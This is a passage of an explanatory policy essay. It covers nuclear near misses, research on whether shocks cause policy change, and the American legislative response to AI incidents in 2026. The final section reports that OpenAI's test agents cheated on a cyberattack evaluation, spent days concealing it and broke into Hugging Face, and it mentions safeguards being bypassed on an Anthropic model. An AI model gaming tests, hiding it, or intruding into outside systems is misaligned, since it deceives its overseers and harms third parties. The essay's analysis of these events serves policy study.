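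In January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a Norwegian rocket launched to study the northern lights. Norway had given notice of the launch, but the crews had not received it. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Some specialists doubt that he seriously considered a nuclear launch, since relations with Washington were good and a war was unlikely to begin with a single rocket.

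The accident near Damascus, Arkansas, began when a repairman dropped a socket down the silo of a Titan II missile and the socket pierced a fuel tank. The missile blew up hours later, on 19 September 1980, and the explosion threw its nine-megaton warhead out of the silo. The warhead did not detonate. Reporters were already nearby, but the Air Force would not confirm that there was a warhead.

### Palomares, Thule and the end of airborne alert

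From 1961 the Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, routinely kept armed B-52s in the air around the clock so that a surprise attack could not destroy all its bombers on the ground. The B-52s carried new "sealed-pit" bombs, in which the nuclear material sat permanently inside a shell of high explosive. In older bombs, the crew kept the nuclear material separate until they armed the weapon.

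Officials knew the risk of this design in 1958. Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission pointed out that a crash could set off the high explosive and scatter plutonium, even without a nuclear explosion. That August a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion "approaches zero".

On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with a tanker plane over Palomares, Spain. The high explosive in two of the B-52's four hydrogen bombs went off and spread plutonium over farmland, as Strauss had warned. Another bomb fell into the sea, and the US Navy took about eighty days to recover it while the world's press followed the search. Spain stopped American planes from carrying nuclear weapons over its territory.

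Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense, proposed ending the airborne alert that year. Missiles and better radar had made it less useful, and it was expensive. The Strategic Air Command objected, and they compromised on four bombers a day. On 21 January 1968, a bomber on one of the remaining flights caught fire and crashed near Thule, Greenland. The high explosive in all four of its nuclear bombs went off. Denmark, which governed Greenland, did not officially allow nuclear weapons there and was two days from a general election. The Air Force took nuclear weapons off the flights almost immediately.

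The Thule crash ended airborne alert flights that McNamara had already proposed stopping, which largely explains why they ended so quickly. They would probably have ended within a few years anyway, because by 1968 the United States also had more than 1,000 land-based missiles and a fleet of missile submarines. The Goldsboro crash in 1961 did not end the flights, because bombers mattered more to the war plan then and no foreign government was complaining about contaminated land.

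### The false alarms reach Congress

The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 did get public attention. On 9 November 1979, simulated data from a test entered the live computers of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. Screens showed a mass Soviet attack. Ten fighters and the President's emergency command plane took off, though the President was not on board. Officers concluded within six minutes that the attack was not real.

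Newspapers reported the story two days later. In *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive published the secret correspondence that followed. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to President Carter on 14 November that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The Americans took almost three weeks to reply and called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought earlier wording of the reply was insulting. He noted that such alerts were not rare, and the complacency about them disturbed him.

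Senator Gary Hart visited NORAD and asked why anyone had been testing software on a live warning system. Officers there told him that they had asked for a separate test computer but their superiors had refused to pay for it. In March 1980 NORAD's commander reported that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition, but these did not cover a different fault that appeared on 3 June. A faulty 46-cent chip began to put the number 2 in place of some of the zeros in NORAD's routine messages, which made it look as though Soviet missiles were on their way, and bomber crews started their engines. The false warning recurred on 6 June, while engineers were trying to reproduce the fault.

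Robert Gates, later a CIA director, told a well-known story in which an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to say that 2,200 missiles were coming. The Archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits the story better because that alarm began at 2.26 a.m. in Washington.

The Senate Armed Services Committee asked Hart and Barry Goldwater to investigate. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, counted 147 occasions in 18 months when officers had met by telephone to assess signals of a possible threat to North America. Four of these led to a more senior conference, but none led to the highest-level conference, which would have included the President. One of the four was on 3 October 1979, when a radar on the West Coast reported a missile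 heading for the sea off Oregon. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, was on the call and described it to Brzezinski that day as "a very chilling experience" (Odom 1979, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*).

The senators concluded that the country had not been close to war and that "the total system worked properly", because people had recognised the computer's mistakes. They still wondered whether officers could cope with a real attack if it arrived amid false data. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, held instead that the messages had "nearly caused an international crisis". The senators' judgement is better supported, since the satellites and radars showed no attack and the command posts noticed this within minutes. But the false warnings came at a calm time, and the political scientist Scott Sagan points out that officers might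 have reacted differently during a political crisis, or if a Soviet missile test had happened at the same moment.

The alarms opened a small window for proposals that already existed. NORAD got its separate test centre, which cost $16 million, and officials gave the approvals in less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18. In 1978 the GAO had recommended replacing the whole computer system, and NORAD now planned to do it by 1988. Hart and Goldwater also used the alarms to argue that federal purchasing rules left NORAD with obsolete computers. Jack Brooks, the House committee chairman after whom the purchasing law was named, asked the GAO to check, and its auditors found no link between his law and the alarms.

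Nobody with comparable influence used the alarms to push for changes to the war plans. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, later argued that plans to launch missiles while under attack had weakened the safeguards against acting on a false warning. Lowering the missiles' readiness would have addressed that danger, but the inquiries were about computers and management.

### Secrecy, victims and repairs

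Secrecy easily explains why B-59 and Petrov's alarm changed nothing at the time, since outsiders could not campaign about events they had never heard of. It also kept the public from learning the most alarming part of the Goldsboro accident. Officials wanted to hide weapon designs from the Soviet Union, but they also had a motive to avoid a backlash. A 1959 Sandia study warned that a nuclear accident could provoke "public and diplomatic reactions leading to disastrous curtailment of military readiness". Its author was trying to make weapons safer, but he also regarded the policy window that an accident could open as a danger.

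When the facts came out late, there was often no decision left to influence. By 2013, the type of bomb involved in the Goldsboro accident was long out of service, and airborne alert had ended 45 years earlier. Such delays continued after the Cold War. According to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), the National Security Archive spent 12 years obtaining a 1990 report on the Able Archer exercise.

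Secrecy cannot explain the weak response to events that the public knew about at once. The Titan II explosion at Damascus, Arkansas, killed an airman and forced local people to leave their homes. Senator David Pryor of Arkansas had already been pressing for better protection for people living near Titan II silos. In October 1981 the Reagan administration announced that it would retire the missile, which was old and costly to maintain. The explosion strengthened the case for retirement, but nobody treated it as a reason to reconsider nuclear missiles in general.

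The absence of victims better explains why the false alarms opened so few windows, though deaths alone did not make much difference. The Goldsboro accident killed three airmen and the Palomares accident killed seven. Palomares and Thule differed in leaving lasting contamination in a foreign country, whose government could withdraw permission for flights or ask awkward questions about bases. Brezhnev also had reason to complain in 1979, but he did so privately, and Washington could reply rudely without much consequence.

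Quick repairs also made the problem seem small. A cheap chip is easy to understand and replace, and once the Pentagon had blamed one, newspapers could report a cause. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, knew this explanation was incomplete. He told Carter that engineers could not make the suspected chip fail again, and that an unrelated fault might someday cause another alert. Headlines from the National Security Archive show that he called the situation "very serious" in another memo after the June alarms. Sagan argues that blaming chips and individual mistakes let officials avoid deeper faults in the design of the command system. The repairs were still worth making, and an organisation that has fixed a fault can honestly tell Congress that it has acted.

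### When survival looks like success

People can know all about a near miss and still find it reassuring. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested this with students and with NASA employees and contractors in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*. In the first study, participants rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager who had a near miss about as highly as the one who succeeded, and rated the one who failed differently from both, although only chance separated the near miss from a failure.

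Further experiments tested whether near misses affected people's own choices. Participants operated a simulated Mars rover and had to weigh progress against possible damage to its wheels. In one experiment, according to Dillon and Tinsley's supplement, everyone saw the same failure data, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. People with near-miss information chose the riskier option more often. The danger felt smaller to them, even though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

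The way a near miss is described can change how people respond to it. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for workplace safety specialists, summarises follow-up research that separates "resilient" near misses, which look like disasters that did not happen, from "vulnerable" ones, which look like disasters that almost did. People took fewer precautions than usual after resilient near misses, and about as many as usual after vulnerable ones. This is discouraging for campaigners, because even a frightening account of a near miss may only remove false comfort without making people more cautious than usual.

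Guiding a simulated rover as a student is very different from responding to a warning screen as a general, so the experiments cannot show why officials acted as they did in 1980. The senators' verdict that the system had worked does fit the pattern. It was also partly reasonable, because a false alarm that officers catch is evidence about the officers as well as the computer. If each of the 147 assessments had carried an independent 2 per cent chance of a disastrous mistake, the chance of getting through all of them safely would have been 0.98 to the power of 147, or about 5 per cent. The perfect record over those 18 months therefore suggests that the risk was below 2 per cent per assessment, but it does not show that the risk was as low as one in a thousand. The record also included no alarms during a crisis like the one over Cuba.

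### What officials changed quietly

Some of the most useful responses to near misses needed no public pressure. On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. Each promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, and to tell the other at once about any accident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. They also agreed to give notice before some missile tests, and if their warning systems detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of war. Diplomats negotiated the agreement during the early talks on limiting long-range missiles. Like the hotline, it cost little and required neither side to give up weapons. But it did not produce a prompt explanation in November 1979, when Brezhnev's complaint referred to press reports.

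Engineers at Sandia had been working on the weapons themselves. A programme to remove the type of cord that pulled out the safety pins at Goldsboro was under way before the crash, and the investigators asked for it to go faster. After the accidents of the 1960s, officials adopted a standard that, in the Archive's summary, the yearly risk of an accidental nuclear explosion should be no more than one in a million for an arsenal of ten thousand or more weapons.

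Later designs used insensitive high explosive, which is much less likely to go off in a crash or fire and so less likely to scatter plutonium. They also protected the firing circuit with "strong links" and "weak links." Strong links are switches that block electricity unless they receive a particular coded signal, which a stray current is very unlikely to match. Weak links are parts that a fire will destroy before it can damage the strong links, so the circuit can no longer set off the bomb.

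New designs did not make the weapons already in service any safer. In the mid-1970s Sandia's experts identified four types that needed urgent attention, including the B53 bomb, which used the same nuclear components as the Damascus warhead. Senior officials reasoned that no weapon had ever gone off by accident, so they could "do more studies" while better weapons gradually entered service. The Defense Department accepted the experts' recommendations in principle in 1979, but a Sandia history finished in 1987 still listed the same four types as a concern. The engineers understood the problem and had several remedies, but nobody outside the weapons programme knew enough to press it to act faster.

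Even open cooperation can stall, as it did after the Norwegian rocket incident. In 2000 the American and Russian presidents agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow to share warnings of missile launches. It never opened, as the two governments argued over taxes and liability and relations worsened.

### India's missile, 2022

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile carried no warhead and landed about 124 kilometres inside the border, damaging property but killing nobody. Pakistan announced the incident the next day, and on 11 March India acknowledged it and blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and a missile takes only minutes to cross between them.

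The public learned within two days that India had accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in March 2022, so secrecy does not explain why the launch failed to prompt reform. Pakistan asked for a joint investigation, but India held its own inquiry and dismissed three air force officers that August. A 2005 agreement already required the two governments to warn each other of ballistic missile tests. Extending it to cruise missiles and accidental launches would have been a modest step, but they did not do so after the inquiry. India had treated the launch as a failure to follow procedures, and Pakistan's decision not to retaliate had left the Indian government under little pressure to negotiate.

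## How much can these cases show about what causes policy change?

Histories of nuclear policy tend to start from events that led to policy changes. Anyone who starts with the Moscow hotline or the Chernobyl conventions will find that a proposal already existed, and may conclude that having one ready caused the change. The near misses are a useful check on that conclusion, because engineers had remedies ready for some of them too, and often waited years for anyone to adopt them.

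### Why failed proposals have to be counted

Researchers call it "selection on the outcome" when someone picks cases because they ended in a new policy. An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose there had been 100 shocks, with these results:

| Invented figures | Government adopted a new policy | Government did not | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready proposal | 16 | 64 | 20% |
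| No ready proposal | 4 | 16 | 20% |

In this example, the government was just as likely to act without a ready proposal as with one, so preparation made no difference. A researcher who looks only at the 20 shocks that led to a new policy will find that 16 of them, or 80 per cent, had a ready proposal. The researcher could mistake this for strong evidence that preparation matters, without seeing that most of the shocks that led to no new policy also had a ready proposal.

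Now suppose that 24 of the failures had a ready proposal and 56 did not, while 16 of the 20 successes still had one. The government then acts after 40 per cent of the shocks that had a ready proposal and after only about 7 per cent of the others. A researcher who studies only the successes cannot tell this situation from the previous one.

The real table for nuclear policy would be hard to fill in because failed proposals leave fewer records and historians write less about events that changed nothing. Even a complete table would show only a correlation between preparation and policy change, since the same politics may produce both the draft and the law, as in Germany.

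### Precedents, hindsight and the missing alternative

Once a law has passed, a similar earlier proposal is easy to find. Chen and Kappelman (2025), in *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, use a collection of 15,299 firearm bills from American state legislatures between 2011 and 2023, more than 1,100 a year. With so many bills, any law a legislature passes after a shooting probably resembles one that somebody had already proposed.

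People also describe the past differently once they know how it turned out. Chatham House (2026), a foreign policy institute in London, compares Chernobyl with other crises to draw lessons for AI governance. It says that Cold War tensions had blocked the two Chernobyl conventions. But the American auditors who examined the dispute in 1985, the year before the accident, reported more ordinary obstacles, such as worries about liability.

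The hardest problem is that nobody can rerun history without the shock or without the proposal. Several explanations of the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, for example, each fit part of the record. The invasion looks like a good example of a policy window, because some officials had wanted to remove Saddam Hussein since the 1990s and the attacks of September 2001 gave them an opportunity. Scholars have also explained it by groupthink, wishful thinking and a deliberate weighing of costs and benefits. Dates can at least eliminate some explanations. Reagan gave one speech fourteen months before Gorbachev took power, so Gorbachev cannot have caused it.

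### Birkland's study of congressional testimony

Birkland avoided part of the selection problem by starting from types of hazard rather than from laws. He examined testimony at congressional hearings on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear power, recording what each witness discussed and whether it was a particular event. He also coded the tone of the testimony as favourable, unfavourable or neutral towards the policy or industry under discussion. Tone is more informative for oil and nuclear power, where companies faced organised critics, than for earthquakes and hurricanes.

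Of the study's findings, the contrast between earthquakes and hurricanes bears most directly on preparation. Seismologists, geologists and engineers had professional societies and, from 1977, a federal earthquake programme to defend and improve. After an earthquake, they could explain to Congress why buildings had collapsed and ask for research or better construction. No comparable group pressed for ways to reduce hurricane damage. Hearings after hurricanes dealt mostly with relief, and many witnesses were local officials and members of Congress who wanted help for their districts.

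This fits the idea that a shock has more effect on policy when organised experts are ready to use it, but the two hazards differ in other ways. Forecasters can see a hurricane coming, so governments can spend money on warnings and evacuation. Nobody can predict an earthquake in that way, so the main defence is stronger buildings. Hurricanes also come every year, so specialists learn less from each new one. Earlier earthquakes, in Alaska in 1964 and near Los Angeles in 1971, had also helped to create the federal programme that later gave the experts their platform.

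Witnesses on nuclear power seldom spoke about a particular event, while witnesses on oil spills did so more often. Birkland attributes this to the damage at Three Mile Island being much harder to see than oil on a beach. A simpler possible reason is that the United States had many oil spills but only one famous accident at a nuclear power station, so nuclear witnesses had fewer events to mention. Nuclear hearings also covered waste, licensing and budgets, which would have filled the time with or without an accident.

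Testimony measures what Congress discussed in public. Committee leaders choose the subject and most of the witnesses, so a change in testimony may reflect a new chairman as much as an event. Counting testimony also gives a cabinet secretary and a local fisherman the same weight. Most importantly for nuclear history, it leaves out decisions made outside public hearings. The main reforms after Three Mile Island came from the NRC and the electricity companies, and the debate over the hydrogen bomb took place in secret.

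### What happens when researchers count many events?

Daniel Nohrstedt, who had studied Sweden's reactor decisions, later tested the broader claim that disasters lead to reform. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) compared 85 countries. Under a UN agreement on reducing disaster risk, governments had rated their own progress on 22 activities from 1 to 5. They checked whether countries with more frequent or more severe disasters than usual in 2007–2011 improved their ratings more in 2011–2015.

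Most countries reported some progress, but its relationship with disasters was very weak and slightly negative, whether disasters were measured by number of events, deaths, people affected or economic losses. Countries with similar experiences also diverged. Chile and Japan both suffered unusually deadly disasters, but Chile's average rating rose by 0.85 while Japan's hardly changed.

The ratings are a weak point because a government may judge itself more harshly after a disaster even as it improves its policies. The study also measures severity against each country's past, so Australia counted as badly hit with 21 deaths, almost three times its long-run average. Few of the events counted would have dominated national politics. The study is still good evidence that more or worse disasters don't bring reform by themselves, but it did not measure whether anyone had a proposal ready.

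Chen and Kappelman studied more dramatic events, mass shootings. They scored 14,585 state legislators each year on their gun-bill votes, then followed 90 legislators affected by 53 shootings in or near their districts. Compared with other legislators, these 90 did not measurably change how they voted. The results rule out an average shift larger than about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small compared with the differences among legislators.

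A case study could have suggested the opposite. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in 2012, a local Republican broke with most of his party and voted for a strict gun law. Taken alone, his vote seems to prove that a shock changes minds, but it was not typical. The researchers also interviewed five California legislators whose districts had suffered shootings, and their accounts of how they responded would have suggested a change in votes. One Republican said party leaders had warned him that each tweet about gun control would cost a million dollars in the next election.

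The method would miss a change that affected all legislators equally, because it compares those near a shooting with the rest. Sandy Hook was national news, so it may have affected people far from Connecticut. Voting records also give little information about which bills reach the floor. In an earlier study, from 2020, Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin found that a mass shooting raised the number of gun bills introduced in a state by about 15 per cent over the following year. In states with Republican legislatures, the number of new laws loosening gun restrictions rose by about 75 per cent. The shootings therefore opened a policy window in those states for the party that already controlled the legislature.

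Poliquin told the UCLA Anderson Review that he expected gun control campaigners to do better in future because they were now well informed and had specific policies to promote. Researchers could test this prediction about preparation by comparing states where campaigners had a bill ready with states where they did not.

### How well has Kingdon's model been tested?

Researchers rarely test Kingdon's model so directly, though they use it more and more. DeLeo and colleagues counted 19 articles applying it in 2014 and 59 in 2022. Most of these articles use the model to explain a case, which is easier than saying in advance what result would count against the model. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, found that most empirical studies engaged only superficially with wider theories of policy. They attributed this to the model's intuitive appeal and low "barrier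 to entry". Cairney later argued that the model's flexible metaphor, usually considered a strength, is its weakness. According to DeLeo and colleagues, some scholars have since agreed on a common set of hypotheses to test.

Shephard, Ellersiek and colleagues (2021), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach in new political contexts*, compared data from 20 countries using Qualitative Comparative Analysis, which sorts cases by the conditions present and looks for combinations that regularly accompany a result. A summary by Teachers College, Columbia University, reports two pathways to changing policies and four to expanding "civic space", citizens' freedom to organise and speak out. Working with insiders was broadly more effective, but on subjects that concerned marginalised communities, campaigners sometimes did better when they added confrontation from outside. If several combinations can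 work, a search for one condition shared by every success may find nothing, even when preparation matters a great deal in some of those combinations.

It is also unclear whether a model drawn from health and transport policy suits nuclear weapons. Health, governance and the environment made up 65 per cent of the articles that DeLeo and colleagues reviewed. Defence and foreign relations were among many subjects that shared the last 19 per cent. Durant and Diehl (1989) argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policy* that the model needed changes before it could cover foreign policy. Kingdon compared the development of proposals to gradual evolution, in which specialists keep recombining familiar ideas. Durant and Diehl wanted the model to allow for sudden, large departures as well.

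Some nuclear policy proposals developed gradually and others quickly. Negotiators improved the limited test ban over four years, much as Kingdon would expect, but a handful of consultants produced the radical Acheson-Lilienthal plan in about two months. Durant and Diehl also wanted more use of the "garbage can" theory that had inspired Kingdon. In that theory, problems, solutions and decision makers move around an organisation more or less separately, and a decision depends partly on which of them happen to come together. This gives chance a larger role, which makes it harder to credit a result to an advocate's preparation.

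### The ozone case and the five conditions

One comparison of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone layer and COVID-19, written for people who work on AI governance, names five conditions that make an international agreement more likely after a shock:

- an existing institution with technical experts and the standing to bring governments together
- clear evidence of what caused the harm
- harm that crosses borders
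- political interests that point towards cooperation
- a solution that governments can adopt quickly

Ozone is its best example. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but manufacturers resisted wider limits. In March 1985 governments agreed on a framework convention in Vienna that required no cuts. Two months later British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole". In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later tightened it, and have now phased out about 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, measured against 1990 levels.

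The UN Environment Programme had organised talks for years before the Montreal Protocol was signed in September 1987, and its director, Mostafa Tolba, was a skilled broker. Reagan's Secretary of State, George Shultz, supported a strong treaty. The case shows how much work can precede a quick agreement, but it fits the list less neatly than it first appears, because scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the ozone hole when the treaty was signed. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later stressed that governments had acted on theory, before there was firm evidence of damage.

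The substitutes were not fully ready either. DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that it could develop them in about five years if regulation created a market, and its promise to stop making CFCs came only in 1988. The fund to help poorer countries comply, which the comparison lists among the prepared tools, dates from 1990.

The hotline, which was not one of the comparison's main cases, offers another test:

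| Condition | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Moscow hotline, 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | UN Environment Programme | A disarmament conference, but no technical agency |
| Clear cause | Not yet established for the ozone hole | Both leaders had experienced the delays |
| Harm across borders | Mostly predicted | None from the delays themselves |
| Interests in favour | Yes, by 1987 | Yes |
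| Ready solution | Limits on CFCs, with substitutes in development | A proposal from 1962 |

Neither agreement fully met all five conditions. In both cases the governments wanted a deal, but that condition is almost circular, because the best evidence that an agreement was in governments' interests is usually that they reached one. The condition would be more useful if a researcher measured those interests before the talks began.

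The comparison also has too few cases for its number of conditions. Five conditions that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, and four main cases can cover at most four of them, so several other lists of conditions would fit just as well. People in the field already cited these cases often, which favours famous successes. The pandemic is also hard to score. Governments disagreed about where the virus came from and competed for vaccines, yet in 2025 members of the World Health Organization adopted a binding agreement after more than three years of talks. That counts as a success if any treaty is enough, but not if the treaty has to be strong. The comparison fairly describes its conditions as a rough map.

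Chatham House compared Chernobyl, the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19, and also concluded that existing institutions and expertise help. It says it did not attempt a "comprehensive crisis audit". Since both comparisons include Chernobyl and COVID-19, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two studies with no cases in common.

One of Chatham House's own examples complicates the link between shocks and policy. An American-led draft to limit HFCs, the gases that replaced many CFCs, was ready years before governments adopted an amendment to the Montreal Protocol at Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016. The draft probably saved time once governments were willing, but it went through because their positions changed, without any sudden disaster.

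Writers on AI repeatedly cite the same few events from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons from that history, and defends the practice against critics who say the two fields are too different. Careful comparison can suggest ideas even across different fields. But the 43 works share much of their evidence because they all draw on the history of one technology, so their agreement is a poor guide to how often preparation succeeds.

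## What did the AI incidents of 2026 lead to?

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law in response to that year's AI incidents, though its members had proposed several and six companies had made voluntary promises to the White House. The best-known incident came in July, when AI agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools.

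### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, president of the AI testing organisation METR, later told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Some 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face. Painter said the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it. He called the break-in an offshoot of the effort to hide the cheating.

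Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that the agents were its own, according to Willison (2026). The attack was sudden and unusual, had an identifiable victim, and had a cause that the public learned within days, so it meets most of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. The harm was far smaller than at Chernobyl, and much of the alarm was about what more capable agents might do.

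In August, OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World*), whereas the oil companies had tried to play down the Exxon Valdez spill. The statement made it hard to dismiss the incident as campaigners' exaggeration, but it did not commit OpenAI to supporting any particular law.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Position in early December |
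|---|---|---|
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | In a House committee |
| 23 July | FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Not passed, and Trahan has proposed a revised version |
| 3 September | Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer (Democrat) and Mike Lawler (Republican) | Proposed only |
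| 10 September | Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opens an inquiry into OpenAI | His subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September |
| 29 September | Senators Ted Cruz (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) report that talks on a joint bill have stalled | No committee action before the November election |
| 29 September | White House accord with AI companies | Signed, but voluntary |
| 1 October | Bill on liability for hacking by AI agents, from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat | Proposed only |
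| 19 November | Outline of the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Discussion draft |
| Early December | MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Proposed only |

### Bills that were ready before July

The evidence of earlier drafting is clearest for the FRONTIER Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft by Obernolte and Trahan on 4 June, six weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) says the July bill was "drawn from the broader Great American AI Act", as the June draft was called. The bill would require the largest developers to publish risk plans, hire independent auditors and report serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan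 bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The incident did affect the debate about the bill's contents. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on containment, meaning measures to keep an AI system inside its test environment (Kelley 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had an even older bill, S. 2938, which they had introduced in September 2025 to create a federal programme for testing advanced AI systems. A year later they pressed Senate leaders for a vote on it. In a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they wrote that incidents involving rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such systems could do. By using the incidents to promote an existing bill, they acted much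 like Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs.

The origin of the AI Kill Switch Act is less certain. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow them or shut them down. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in an emergency, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Lieu and Moran introduced it only two days after OpenAI's disclosure, so drafting may have begun before then.

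The bill's definitions also fit the incident badly. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident must happen outside "structured testing", and that the bill covers only systems a company offers to others. The Hugging Face break-in began during a test and involved an unreleased model. This suggests the sponsors had written most of the bill with other dangers in mind. But they may have excluded tests on purpose, since companies run them to find dangerous behaviour and might run fewer if they had to report each discovery.

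The idea was older. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Lieu and Moran also had a more recent reason to act. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to restrict two new models from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, after a report that researchers had bypassed the safeguards on one of them. Anthropic had to suspend access for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. A bill setting out when and how the government could stop a model would have been timely even without the break-in.

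### Bills that came afterwards

Gottheimer and Lawler's Stop Rogue AI Act appeared six weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. It would give the US National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write standards for organisations that use agents. These would cover practices such as keeping an inventory of agents and tamper-proof logs of what they do. Most organisations could ignore the standards, though the bill would push federal contractors to meet them. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) lists several cybersecurity and internet companies among the bill's supporters. The bill might help a company like Hugging Face notice strange agents on its network, but it would do much less to stop a developer from losing control of a test.

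Hawley and Murphy went further with a bill that would make the developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). They proposed it the day after Hawley's hearing, where he summed up his view as "if you break it, you pay for it". Hawley had already co-sponsored a more general bill on liability for AI products in September 2025.

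The SAFE AI Act fits the incident best. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November and were still asking experts for comments on the text. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a later discussion draft, under which government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. Developers would be liable for unintended harm their models caused third parties. Both provisions would apply to a case like Hugging Face, where an unreleased model attacked an outside company.

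The AI bills show the same trade-off as the Patriot Act between acting quickly and fitting the law to the problem, though none has passed. The sponsors of the Kill Switch Act had a bill within days, but it would probably not have covered the incident that drew attention to it. The SAFE AI Act would cover that incident, but its sponsors took four months to produce an outline.

Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. Its text came after the incident, but Hawley and Blumenthal had already proposed a similar idea, licensing for advanced AI, in 2023.

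| | SAFE AI | MONITOR | Revised FRONTIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Binding federal safety standards | Yes | Approval needed before release | No |
| Power to block dangerous models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE AI the strongest of the three, partly because it would let the government limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI systems that do AI research. Its main weakness is that most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

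### The accord and the state laws

The President could act without Congress. On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of AI companies announced a voluntary accord, though on 14 September he had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

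As after Sputnik, the first measure was the one that needed the fewest people's consent. Its main ideas also predated it. The FRONTIER Act included outside audits, and a June executive order had already set up a voluntary scheme that let the government examine leading models before release. A company that misses the December deadline will not have broken a law, though it may embarrass itself and annoy the White House.

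The binding American rules written specifically for developers of the most advanced models come from the states. The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, and Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describe them:

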